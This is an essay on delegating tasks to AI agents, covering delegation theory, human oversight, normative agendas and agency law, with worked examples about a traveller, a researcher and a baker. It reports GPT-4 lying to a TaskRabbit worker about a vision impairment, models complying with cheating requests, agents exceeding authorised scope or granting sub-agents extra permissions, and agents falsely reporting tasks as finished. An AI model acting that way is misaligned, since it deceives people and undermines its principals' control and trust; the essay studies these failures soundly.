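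Sponsorship is worse. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which the operator's instructions to a model gently hinted at a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. On average, ten open-source models chose the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time. For Jonas, a €560 flight would bring the total to €845, which is still under his limit. His instruction would therefore not protect him, and his money would go toward somebody else's plan, like the commission in Dana's case.

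The models' choice was fairly easy to change. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent, and for two OpenAI models it fell from 53.0 per cent to zero. Jonas could regain much of his influence over the choice by adding one sentence, if he knew he needed to.

### From closed to open delegation

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone proposed a theory of such arrangements in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They develop it in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, where one agent, the client, delegates by including an action of another, the contractor, in its own plan. This fits well with Bratman's picture, since the contractor's action fills a gap in the client's plan.

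The weakest grade of delegation requires no communication. Jonas might leave his charger at home because a colleague always brings one, and the colleague needn't know that he is counting on her. The client must want the result, believe the other person will produce it in time, and prefer not to do it himself. Strict delegation requires an agreement, in which the contractor knows the client is relying on her and commits to the task. *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* (Castelfranchi, 2009) distinguishes both from institutional delegation in organisations, where the client also gives the other person powers, resources and some responsibility. Jonas gave the AI agent more than he gave his colleague, because the agent has his card and the power to use it.

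Delegation also varies in how much the client specifies. In closed delegation, he sets the procedure and the contractor only carries it out. In open delegation, he specifies a result or an abstract task and the contractor works out how to achieve it. Someone who delegates openly therefore also delegates the searching, planning and choosing, whether or not he realizes it. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that this is often unavoidable, because the client doesn't know enough about the circumstances to specify every step. Even a contractor with a fixed procedure has to monitor and adapt her work. They also describe a second kind of open delegation, in which the contractor decides whether to act at all, as when Jonas says, "Upgrade me if it's worth it."

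The contractor can also do something different from what the client asked, for the client's own good. The right-hand column covers a hypothetical case in which Jonas typed "Book the Tuesday evening flight to Edinburgh."

| Kind of help | What the contractor does | Jonas's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Books that flight |
| Overhelp | More than he asked, without changing his plan | Also signs him up for the conference dinner |
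| Critical help | Gets the result by a different plan | Books a cheaper flight to Glasgow and a train |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and does more | Books Glasgow and the dinner |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest he overlooked, at the expense of what he asked | Learns about the recital from an e-mail and buys him an online pass instead |

Jonas's actual instruction didn't say how to get to Glasgow, so flying there would be literal help. The more open the delegation, then, the less he can complain that the AI agent departed from his plan. He could still complain about the dinner, since it isn't a way of getting to the conference.

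Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most conflicts over extra help to end quickly, because the contractor means well and the client has usually entitled her to take the initiative. They describe this entitlement as a shared understanding that the client won't oppose what the contractor does or be astonished by it. This is a rather good test of what an open instruction covers. Jonas would have no right to be astonished if his agent booked a hotel near the conference, but he would if it took out a credit card in his name to earn air miles. Conflicts last longer when the contractor's initiative interferes with other parts of the plan, when the client thinks it won't work, or when the contractor wasn't entitled to take it.

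AI agents seem to astonish their users fairly often. The failures that Mittal and colleagues classified include expanding a task beyond what the user authorised, for example by taking on extra work or installing things, and giving sub-agents (other AI agents that the first one recruits) more permissions than the user allowed. Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory covers overeager agents but not agents that also serve a sponsor, because they deliberately left out contractors with goals of their own.

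### The start button argument

Strict delegation requires a contractor who accepts the task. Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that software can't accept a task, so launching an AI system is activation rather than strict delegation.

Calderonio imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until someone presses a start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise a substitute from other parts and finish a car that works but differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that they decided to do this, because they were executing a program that already allowed for such adaptations. The same would be true if the factory could make any object a person asked for. Delegating means transferring a function to someone who accepts it and takes responsibility for it, and a machine can't accept a function if it is unable to refuse.

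People also respond to triggers, such as alarm clocks. But Calderonio argues that someone who hears an alarm can stay in bed, and would do something even if it never rang, whereas a program does nothing until someone activates it. Calderonio also considers a clause that makes the machine refuse at random, and attributes those refusals to the programmer who added it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "delegation" means. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, weak delegation does not require acceptance and can involve a contractor without a mind. Calderonio grants that a person can unilaterally hand a task to a program. *Delegation as a communicative act* analyses delegation as a speech act. Typing a sentence that the AI agent has to interpret looks more like a speech act than pressing a button does.

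The more substantial claim is that the robots' improvising isn't a choice, but the need for a start button doesn't establish that. A human travel agent books nothing for Jonas until he calls her, yet she still chooses his hotel. She could have turned him down, but the freedom to refuse a job is different from the freedom to decide how to do it. A conscript ordered to dig a trench may be unable to refuse, but he still decides where to put the soil. An AI agent could also be free to decide how to do a job, even if Calderonio is right about its freedom to refuse.

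His argument works better for blame. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon chose to launch it and could foresee that it might pick the wrong target. But like Köhler's point about armed robots, this doesn't settle who selected the victim.

### Getting a machine to cheat

The argument starts from a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, an AI evaluation group, prompted the model to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When the testers asked the model to reason about this, it concluded that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, though nobody had instructed it to lie.

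In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people take advantage of this kind of gap. In the first two of the paper's four studies, American participants saw ten die rolls on a screen. Each roll paid as many cents as the number reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

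Some participants reported the die rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report them. Some of those using the program wrote explicit rules for what to report for each face of the die. Others chose a set of past reports to train the program on: an accurate set, a partly inflated one, or one made up entirely of sixes. The rest gave the program a goal by setting a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

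| How participants reported | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Honest in both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 152 | 205 | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Examples | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Goal | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

In study 1, the researchers assigned people to delegate. In study 2, people offered a program could decline it, and the table includes only the half or so who used it. The results were nearly the same in both studies, so dishonest people choosing to delegate doesn't fully explain them.

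Köbis and colleagues think that giving an agent goals or examples lets people cheat without having to see themselves as cheats. That is plausible, but they found no clear pattern when they asked about moral emotions such as guilt. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation either, because honesty fell by 20 points even among people who had to spell out each false report, a drop the researchers hadn't expected.

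The goal figure needs some care because only the last notch at the accuracy end of the dial counted as honest, and some people may have chosen the middle without much thought. But the pattern held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

People instruct today's AI agents in sentences rather than with a dial. In study 3, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a language model, and judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. That share is close to the one for explicit rules and far below the one for the dial. Independent raters put it at 40 per cent, perhaps because some writers only hinted at cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who asked the machine to do what it thought was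 right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

### What human and machine delegates do with a dishonest request

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to 975 people and to language models. The people earned more if they reported what the principal had wanted. Both the people and the models nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. When asked to cheat as much as possible, many of the people reported the true rolls, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time.

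A fourth study used a tax return instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people followed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models followed about 95 per cent in the dice task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

The difference came mostly from the delegates. In the dice task, there was no good evidence that principals asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In the tax task, they asked machines to cheat slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9 per cent of income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for people.

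Warnings against dishonesty reduced the models' compliance. The most effective was a flat ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the principal's message, but a principal who wants to cheat won't add one. General reminders about fairness, placed in the operator's instructions, would be easier to use widely, but most of the models kept cheating despite them.

The replications so far seem to be the team's own, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) accepts the findings, predicts that dishonesty will grow as people delegate more, and calls for research on how to limit it. Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating made people more cooperative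 when a group faced a shared danger. But the same paper describes an older experiment in which people deciding how much to give away tended to pick the human delegates who would give least. Köbis and colleagues similarly found that participants preferred delegates with a record of dishonest reports, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Vague on purpose

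Suppose the cheapest fare Jonas is entitled to would bring his trip to €930. A student fare would bring it under €900, and the reseller gives that fare to anyone who ticks a box. Jonas isn't a student, but when he types his usual sentence, the AI agent ticks the box.

If Jonas knew nothing about fares, the AI agent came up with the false claim. He could reasonably be astonished and say that he had never asked anyone to lie. But suppose he had looked at the fares the night before and knew that ticking the box was the only way to get one under €900. He typed the same sentence because he preferred not to tick the box himself. In that case his plan only looks partial, because he had already chosen the means and left it out of the message.

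Jonas can't easily claim that he expected the lie but didn't intend it, even if he would have been just as happy with an honest fare. People can expect something without intending it, and Bratman's theory allows for this, but what they expect and don't intend is usually a side effect, such as the noise an aeroplane makes. The lie was how Jonas got the price, and he knew there was no other way. The same goes for people who turned the dial to "maximize profit". Nobody could honestly get more than 35 cents out of those ten rolls, so they had no honest version of the goal in mind.

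So keeping a goal vague on purpose doesn't seem to make a principal any less responsible for the result he was counting on. He is more clearly responsible than someone who left the goal vague by accident. Giving the job to a person who might well refuse would make some difference, because whether anyone lied would then depend on her decision too. That excuse is much weaker when he gives the job to a machine that complies 98 per cent of the time.

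Even a principal who knows what they're asking for doesn't choose every detail. When participants set the dial between the two ends, the program worked out a target total, then picked rolls at random and changed them until they all added up to it. Someone who chose a middle setting chose to inflate the total, but nothing in that choice or in the program's method gave a reason for a specific change, such as turning the fourth roll from a one into a three.

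## An AI secretary that works from standing instructions

Jonas's instruction no longer applied once he had a ticket, but a standing instruction applies to every case of a certain kind until somebody changes it. Its effects therefore add up, and the person who gave it may object to the total without objecting to any single act.

### A week of reasonable refusals

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines the less important ones, getting through dozens of items an hour. Suppose the researcher's name is Miriam.

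Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a decent reason. Miriam is busy at that hour, or she has never met the person, or the subject has little to do with her work. But students tend to ask at short notice, when collaborators and journalists have already taken the slots, so over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. Miriam considers supervision one of the most important parts of her job and would reject this pattern as soon as she saw it.

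Some invented figures show how the pattern can stay hidden even if Miriam has to approve every refusal. Forty people ask for a meeting in one week, 12 of them students. The agent would refuse nine of the students (75 per cent) and six of the other 28 people (21 per cent). In one case, it asks her whether to decline a student who wants to come on Wednesday at two, when she is seeing a collaborator, and the right answer is yes. She could answer all fifteen requests correctly and still end the week with a result she would never have chosen.

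More approval gates would have caught more in Dana's case, because hers missed what happened between them. Miriam already has a gate at every refusal, and the fault lies in the fifteen refusals taken together. She might notice that this is the fifth student refused since Monday, but she isn't prompted to compare refusals. If she has to look at dozens of items an hour, she may as well answer the messages herself.

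In a second example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a researcher who has asked for it and can use it. After six such exchanges, a confidential paper is in circulation. Miriam can discover this by checking the totals afterwards, but by then the paper is already out. Baum and colleagues conclude that she has to exercise part of her control before the agent starts, by setting the terms on which it works.

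### Tracking and tracing

Their proposal builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it is the demand that humans, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out that nobody had a detailed theory of such control and proposed two necessary conditions for it.

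They didn't think having a person in the loop was enough, because that person's whole job might be to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often decide without complete information, and that gathering it would take the time the system is meant to save.

The first condition, tracking, draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an act only if the process behind it responds to reasons. They call this "guidance control", which differs from Frankfurt's guidance. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a person in the street but still be unable to do it.

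Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine this with Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A man watching a tennis final sees that Federer is about to win and goes to make coffee. While he is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. He comes back in time to see Federer win the last point of that match, and believes Federer has won this year's. Federer does go on to win. The man's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know that Federer won, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost. A program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies had a similar fault. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

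A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour would change whenever the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts changed. Miriam's agent tracks some of her reasons, since it would have accepted the student's request if Miriam had been free on Wednesday. But suppose two of her students enter their final term, which gives her a strong reason to see them more often. The agent still refuses them as before, because it uses how early people ask as a stand-in for how much the meeting matters, much as the program used snow.

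Tracking is close to Bishop's sensitivity condition, and Peacocke's neurophysiologist example shows that it can't settle who authored an action either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead ask when people remain morally responsible for what a system does. On their account, a system can even do wrong while under meaningful human control. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the commander is culpable because the weapon is serving the commander's reasons.

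Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one designer or user to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where we trace responsibility for the crash back to the decision to drink. Tracing fails when one person has the knowledge and another has the sense of responsibility. Miriam's software developer may know that the agent favours early requests but consider diaries the customer's responsibility. Miriam feels responsible for her students but may believe that the agent can tell which meetings matter to her.

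### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition leaves open which reasons a system should track, and whose. On the first question, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio distinguished proximal reasons, which are close to a single act, from distal ones, which are broader and more distant in time. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* sets out their scale, which runs from values through norms and plans to intentions. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every reason to brake, merge or give way and still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, Miriam's agent handled proximal reasons well, such as a slot being taken, but missed the distal reason that she is these students' supervisor.

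Herman Veluwenkamp raised two difficulties with this. The first concerns the difference between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which actually count for or against an act. After a bad week of marking, Miriam may want to avoid students, and an agent that tracked her motives would turn them away. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control must track normative reasons.

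That leads to his second difficulty. On many consequentialist theories, a normative reason is a reason for everyone. If an hour of supervision would do a lot of good, Miriam, her head of department and the agent's developer all have a reason to favour it. A system that tracks such a reason isn't tracking any particular person's reason, so we can't use tracking to work out who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from Miriam's roles. She has a reason to see these students because she is their supervisor, and a reason to protect the manuscript because she belongs to an institution with a confidentiality policy. Even if everyone ultimately has reason to respect confidentiality, it is in her instructions because of her position. They accept that this limits their theory to cases where somebody holds such a role.

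The reply does identify Miriam, but she seems to be responsible because of her role, with tracking showing only how well the agent served it. If the agent had ignored the students' needs completely, she would still have been their supervisor. Roles can also overlap. If a student has two supervisors, both have the same reason, and the theory would need a further criterion for which of them has to answer for a refusal.

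### The normative agenda

A good human secretary would probably have seen the problem by Wednesday. She would have picked up from colleagues how the group treats its students, and Miriam could have asked her whether she saw why it mattered. Baum and colleagues think neither route is reliable with an AI agent. An agent may well give an excellent answer to Miriam's question, but nothing guarantees that its later choices will follow from it. She therefore has to write down what a secretary would absorb, in a document they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here with entries Miriam might write:

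- **Purposes**, with priorities where they conflict: keep my diary workable, but put supervision ahead of press interviews.
- **Authorisation boundaries**, on what the agent may do and with which data and people: accept and decline meetings, but don't promise money.
- **Considerations**, for cases the rules don't settle: students often ask late because they have only just got stuck.
- **Escalation triggers**, which return control to a person: ask me if a student has had two refusals in a row.

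Much of this comes from her roles before she writes anything. For example, a confidentiality policy applies to her whether or not she mentions it. Her roles also create conflicts that she has to settle, such as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

The agenda can't be only a list of fixed rules, because new facts can make a good rule stop applying. Miriam may let the agent decline unexpected requests from journalists, but that permission lapses if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. She couldn't have listed every such exception beforehand, so the agenda includes considerations as well as boundaries. By itself, the agenda only states what Miriam wants. To affect what the agent does, it also needs something like training that disposes the agent to follow it, limits built into the software, or outside controls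 that block certain actions.

She then specifies the agenda, lets the agent run, inspects what it did, and revises the agenda for the next run. Baum and colleagues base this cycle on the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automatic systems into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. People monitor badly over long periods, and the more a system does by itself, the less they can monitor it without losing the benefit of automation. So the supervisor does more of her work before and after the run.

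On Friday, Miriam reads the week's record, finds the nine refused students, and realizes she had a priority she never wrote down. She may also find cases where the agent had to choose between two considerations she hadn't ranked, and a student may raise an objection she hadn't considered. To make this review practical, the software must let her write reasons as well as settings, show her patterns as well as the full log, and apply her changes before the next run.

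Under this cycle, the agenda's faults affect people during the first week, before anyone revises it. A revision on Friday doesn't help a student whose deadline was Wednesday. Inspection protects people only against harm that takes longer than one cycle to become permanent. Miriam could find some faults earlier by testing a draft agenda on simulated requests, as Baum and colleagues suggest, and the escalation triggers would catch some during the run.

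### Answering for what nobody could foresee

The agenda can fail at four points, and different people have to answer for the results.

| Failure | What might happen to the students | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Miriam never mentions supervision | Miriam |
| Translation | She writes that students come first, but the software turns this into a flag that it can't weigh against anything else | The provider |
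| Compliance | The agent has the right priorities and refuses the students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Miriam doesn't read the record, or the provider has made it unreadable | Miriam or the provider |

Harm can occur even when nothing on this list went wrong. Suppose the agenda was sensible, the agent followed it, and Miriam read the record every week, but a confidential draft still leaked through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before. Baum and colleagues hold that Miriam must answer for this too. They call this strict moral answerability, a notion that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. Being answerable means that others may demand reasons from you. The collaborator whose work leaked may demand them from Miriam, and she owes a reply even if she is not to blame. She might justify what happened, excuse it, show that preventing it was not part of her role, deny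 that her agent caused it, or apologise.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has an opportunity to avoid what they can't foresee. Kiener replies that Miriam had no opportunity to stop this particular leak, but she had a different kind of opportunity, because she had many chances to take precautions against leaks. Taking precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons to avoid leaks.

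Some reply does seem due. A host whose carefully cooked dinner makes a guest ill owes the guest an account of what was in it, though not a confession of carelessness. But it is hard to decide how broadly to describe the harm. Miriam could take precautions against leaks, but hardly against "anything going wrong", and a broad enough description would make her answerable for nearly everything the agent touches. Her role has to set the limit, so the theory is only as precise as the definition of that role.

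In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) reaches a similar position through an argument about delegation. In one example, a lifting robot in a care home wrenches a resident's shoulders after he expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. Porter attributes the injury to the people who decided to delegate, including those who designed and approved the robot, although none of them controlled or foresaw it. In Porter's view, they are also to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the robot didn't justify the risk. For Baum and colleagues, Miriam and the provider could likewise both be fully answerable for the same leak, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided among people.

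None of this shows that Miriam leaked the draft, and Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who must compensate the collaborator.

### Luck and the appearance of control

A colleague of Miriam's might write exactly the same agenda but have no problems, because their students book weeks ahead. Critics might say that the theory treats Miriam's bad luck as a fault, since her agenda looks inadequate only because of when her students write. Baum and colleagues reply that both researchers are answerable for their agents whatever happens. Luck affects only what sort of answer they can give, and Miriam has a good excuse if nobody could have expected her to foresee the problem.

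That deals with blame but not with the burden of having to explain what happened. Nobody will ask her colleague to explain the agenda, because no student has a complaint. Baum and colleagues accept that the theory moves luck around without removing it, and add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. That is plausible for a supervisor, but it would be less so for someone whose employer had imposed the agent on her.

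A more serious objection is that this paperwork may only look like control. Miriam could keep a polished agenda and complete inspection records while the agent did much as it would have done anyway. Yan's rule-writers similarly felt in control while blocking the least. Baum and colleagues concede that nothing in their framework rules this out, but argue that the framework makes the illusion easier to identify. A real agenda contains reasons as well as boxes to tick, a real inspection looks at patterns, and Miriam remains answerable whether or not she did either properly.

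Only the first two of these help anyone detect the illusion, and only if someone looks. The tracking condition suggests a more direct check. Miriam could change one line of the agenda, put last week's forty requests through the agent again without sending anything, and count the refused students. The agenda is affecting the agent's decisions if the count changes, say from nine to three, but not if it stays at nine.

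The records can also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks that the system showed were unfinished. Baum and colleagues think the evidence suggests that current agents don't meet their conditions, and they would postpone high-risk uses until agents do. Keeping a diary is not usually high-risk, and a weekly check against the real calendar may be enough for Miriam.

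### Inside, at the edge and outside

An agenda says what matters, but the agent still has to decide whether it may send a particular reply. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, offer a formal answer in what they call a delegation envelope, a set of actions that someone has authorised in advance. Of all the actions *A* open to the agent, the envelope *D* contains those that meet four conditions:

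$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}$$

Here σ means that the action fits the task, ε that it rests on admissible evidence, π that it uses a permitted method, and ι that the agent has the authority for it. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action that fails any one condition is outside the envelope. The agent takes actions inside the envelope, asks about those at the boundary, and either abstains from those outside it or escalates them to a person.

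As it stands, the formula has no boundary region, because every action is either in the set or not. A second version brings in uncertainty. The agent may act only if the probability that all four conditions hold is high enough for the severity *R* of the action:

$$\Pr[\sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)] \geq \alpha(R(a))$$

The threshold α never falls as the severity rises. A single threshold still gives only two results, so suppose Miriam adds that the agent should ask whenever it falls short of the threshold by 0.10 or less. Suppose three messages then arrive, with numbers invented for this example.

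| Message | What is in doubt | Probability | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator wants to start Tuesday's budget meeting half an hour later, and Miriam is free | Almost nothing | 0.98 | 0.80 | The agent accepts |
| A student needs an hour tomorrow, and the only slot belongs to a journalist | Authority: supervision comes first, but may the agent break an appointment it has confirmed? | 0.85 | 0.90 | The agent asks Miriam |
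| A researcher elsewhere wants the unpublished manuscript, which the agent may no longer send | Authority: Miriam has now withdrawn it | 0.02 | 0.99 | The agent sends nothing and passes the message on |

The probability column is the weak point because the agent has to estimate those figures itself. If it is overconfident about the student's message, it will cancel the journalist without asking. As a partial test, Armesto and Kolb propose rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and measuring how much the envelope changes. Ideally, what the agent may do would change with the priorities in the instructions and not with their wording.

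Their most useful point for Miriam is that an envelope for single actions isn't enough. An institution may let the same person draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition *G* on the whole sequence:

$$D^{*} = \{(a_1, \ldots, a_k) : a_1 \in D_1 \land \ldots \land a_k \in D_k \land G(a_1, \ldots, a_k)\}$$

Miriam could use *G* to let the agent refuse at most four students a week without asking her. The fifth student might then be treated differently from the first despite making an identical request. Whether the agent was authorised to refuse the fifth student would depend on what it had already done, so nobody could tell from the request alone. Miriam also has to know which total to limit, and she learned that only from the first bad week.

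Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework in use, and Armesto and Kolb are executives of a company that builds related systems. They stress that "authorised" means only that an action complies with a policy, which may be bad.

### One decision or a hundred

Approving acts and approving rules can also give different results even when no pattern is hidden and no information is missing. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

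Now suppose someone has to make this same choice in a hundred independent cases at once. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds at most 33 times, which has a probability of about 0.04 per cent. Insisting on the certain option here would be strangely cautious.

Thoma uses the example to raise what she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent might act for a low-level agent, such as the user who would otherwise have made the decision, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls thousands of decisions. It may be reasonable for a user who faces the choice once to want caution, and for a designer who considers the combined outcome to prefer the gamble. Neither is inconsistent, because they face different choices, but the software can follow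 only one of them. Thoma thinks it is somewhat unfair to hold either responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

Letting users set their own attitude to risk would respect reasonable disagreement, but would almost certainly produce worse results overall. Letting designers decide would improve the overall results, but take away choices that people used to make for themselves. Thoma doesn't claim to have resolved this conflict.

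A milder version shows how this affects Miriam. Every Monday her agent can either confirm one student for a free hour or hold the hour for a group session that helps three students but goes ahead only half the time. If the agent asks her each Monday, she may well choose the certain student, whose name is in front of her. Choosing that student every week helps 40 students over a 40-week teaching year. Always holding the hour for the group helps 60 on average, with only about a 2 per cent chance of helping fewer than 40.

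Thoma notes that someone who very often faces a risky choice may have reason to take the wider view even as an individual. Miriam is in that position, because she decides each Monday and could also set the policy for the year. The figures favour the policy, but they depend on two assumptions. The first is that the sessions succeed or fail independently, which they won't if exams cancel five in a row. The second is that it is reasonable to add up the benefits to different students, even though helping three in May does nothing for the one who needed Miriam in March.

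### Approving acts and approving rules

So Miriam can approve every act and still reject the total, as she did with the refusals. She can also approve a rule and dislike some of the acts that follow from it, as she will on a Monday when the group session falls through. In that case, saying she would have decided differently if asked isn't enough to show that the agent exceeded its authority, because she gave up deciding case by case in return for a better year.

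If Miriam's rule covers the lost Monday, then on Ludwig's account of proxies Miriam herself held that hour for the group, much as his investor buys shares he has never heard of. Each of the nine refusals may also be hers, because each fell within what she had authorised, but nobody decided to turn away three-quarters of the students. The agent had no such aim, and Miriam's instructions didn't mention it. She has to answer to the students for this pattern even though she didn't intend it, and once she has read Friday's record and left the agenda unchanged, she can no longer call it an accident.

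Standing rules therefore suit meetings, because a slot next week can often make up for a refusal this week. The secretary should ask for Miriam's approval before sharing the manuscript, because she can't get it back afterward, and the request should include the number of people who already have it.

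## How agency law treats control, authority and approval afterwards

An unauthorised contract is easier to fix afterwards than a leaked manuscript. If somebody makes a deal in another person's name without permission, that person can approve it later, and the deal then binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. Lawyers call this ratification. Its rules developed around human agents, so it helps to start with a human example.

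### An oven for $12,000

Ruth runs a bakery. She asks Karl, who knows about kitchen equipment, to buy her a used oven for no more than $10,000. Karl finds a good one and signs a contract in Ruth's name to buy it for $12,000. When he tells her, she says "fine".

American judges often look up agency rules in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests before his own. Under the definition, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes, Karl becomes Ruth's agent when she shows that she wants him to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control" and he agrees.

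Control here is a continuing right, which Ruth doesn't have to exercise. She can ring Karl while he is haggling and tell him to offer less or come home, and he has to obey. He is still her agent even if she keeps her phone off all week. The Restatement's commentary requires only that she remain able throughout to assess his work, give him new instructions and revoke his authority. A dealer who promises to supply an oven for $10,000 isn't her agent, because she can hold him to his promise but can't tell him how to find the oven. Ruth doesn't lose the power to revoke Karl's authority just by promising to leave him alone, though she might owe him damages for breaking the promise.

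This requires much less of Ruth than Frankfurt's guidance would, since she could learn about the oven a week late and Karl would have been acting under her control all along.

Karl has actual authority for an act if, when he does it, he reasonably believes that Ruth wants him to, based on what she has said or done. His authority covers whatever is incidental to the job, so he may hire a van to go and look at the oven. But Karl can't reasonably believe that Ruth wants to pay $12,000, so he signed without actual authority.

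Ruth may have to pay anyway. Suppose she had told the seller "Karl does my buying" and never mentioned a limit. The seller could then reasonably believe, because of what she said, that Karl had the power to sign. This is called apparent authority, and it binds Ruth for the full $12,000, though she may claim her loss from Karl because he disobeyed her. If the seller had only Karl's word for it, the contract doesn't bind Ruth. The seller has a claim against Karl instead, because someone who signs for another person implicitly guarantees that he has the power to.

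Ruth's "fine" matters most if she wasn't already bound. It then ratifies the contract, giving it the same effect as if Karl had had actual authority when he signed. Installing the oven without saying anything would also have ratified it. She has to ratify the whole contract or none of it, so she can't keep the oven and pay only $10,000. She also can't ratify after the seller has backed out.

She also has to know the material facts. If Karl said only "I got the oven" and Ruth assumed that he had kept to the limit, her "fine" doesn't bind her to the higher price. Her position would be weaker if he had said "it came to a bit more than we discussed". That would have given her a reason to ask how much more, and a court may conclude that she accepted the risk of approving the deal without knowing.

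Ratification is strange from the standpoint of action theory. Nothing Davidson's climber says afterwards can change whether he let go of the rope intentionally. Yet whether Ruth counts as having bought an oven on Tuesday can depend on what she says on Thursday, because the legal question is whom the seller can hold to the contract, not who controlled the signing.

### A yes to a prompt that nobody read

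The knowledge rule mostly doesn't help people who approve prompts without reading them, because a prompt usually comes before the act. Dana's yes at step 22 was authorisation, not ratification, and authorisation depends on what a person reasonably appears to want. People who sign a contract without reading it are generally bound by it, and a court would probably treat approval of an unread prompt similarly.

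Some systems act first and then show the user the result, and approval at that point is closer to ratification. The ratification rule protects only people who don't realize they are missing something, so it doesn't protect someone who approves a result without looking at it, because she knows she hasn't looked.

Dana's better defence is that the prompt contained so little. Her yes authorised a $300 payment to the hall and nothing about lunch. At step 39 she read and approved the announcement. If it listed the first talk at half past ten, her approval looks like ratification of the promise to the speaker, assuming that promise needed ratifying. She learned about lunch only from the evening summary. If she read that line and did nothing while the caterer gave the slot away, a court might take her silence as consent.

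### Putting software in Karl's place

All of this treats Dana's AI agent as if it were Karl, which the Restatement doesn't allow. Under its commentary, only a person who can hold rights and owe duties can be an agent. A computer program is an instrumentality of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither its user nor its designer expected.

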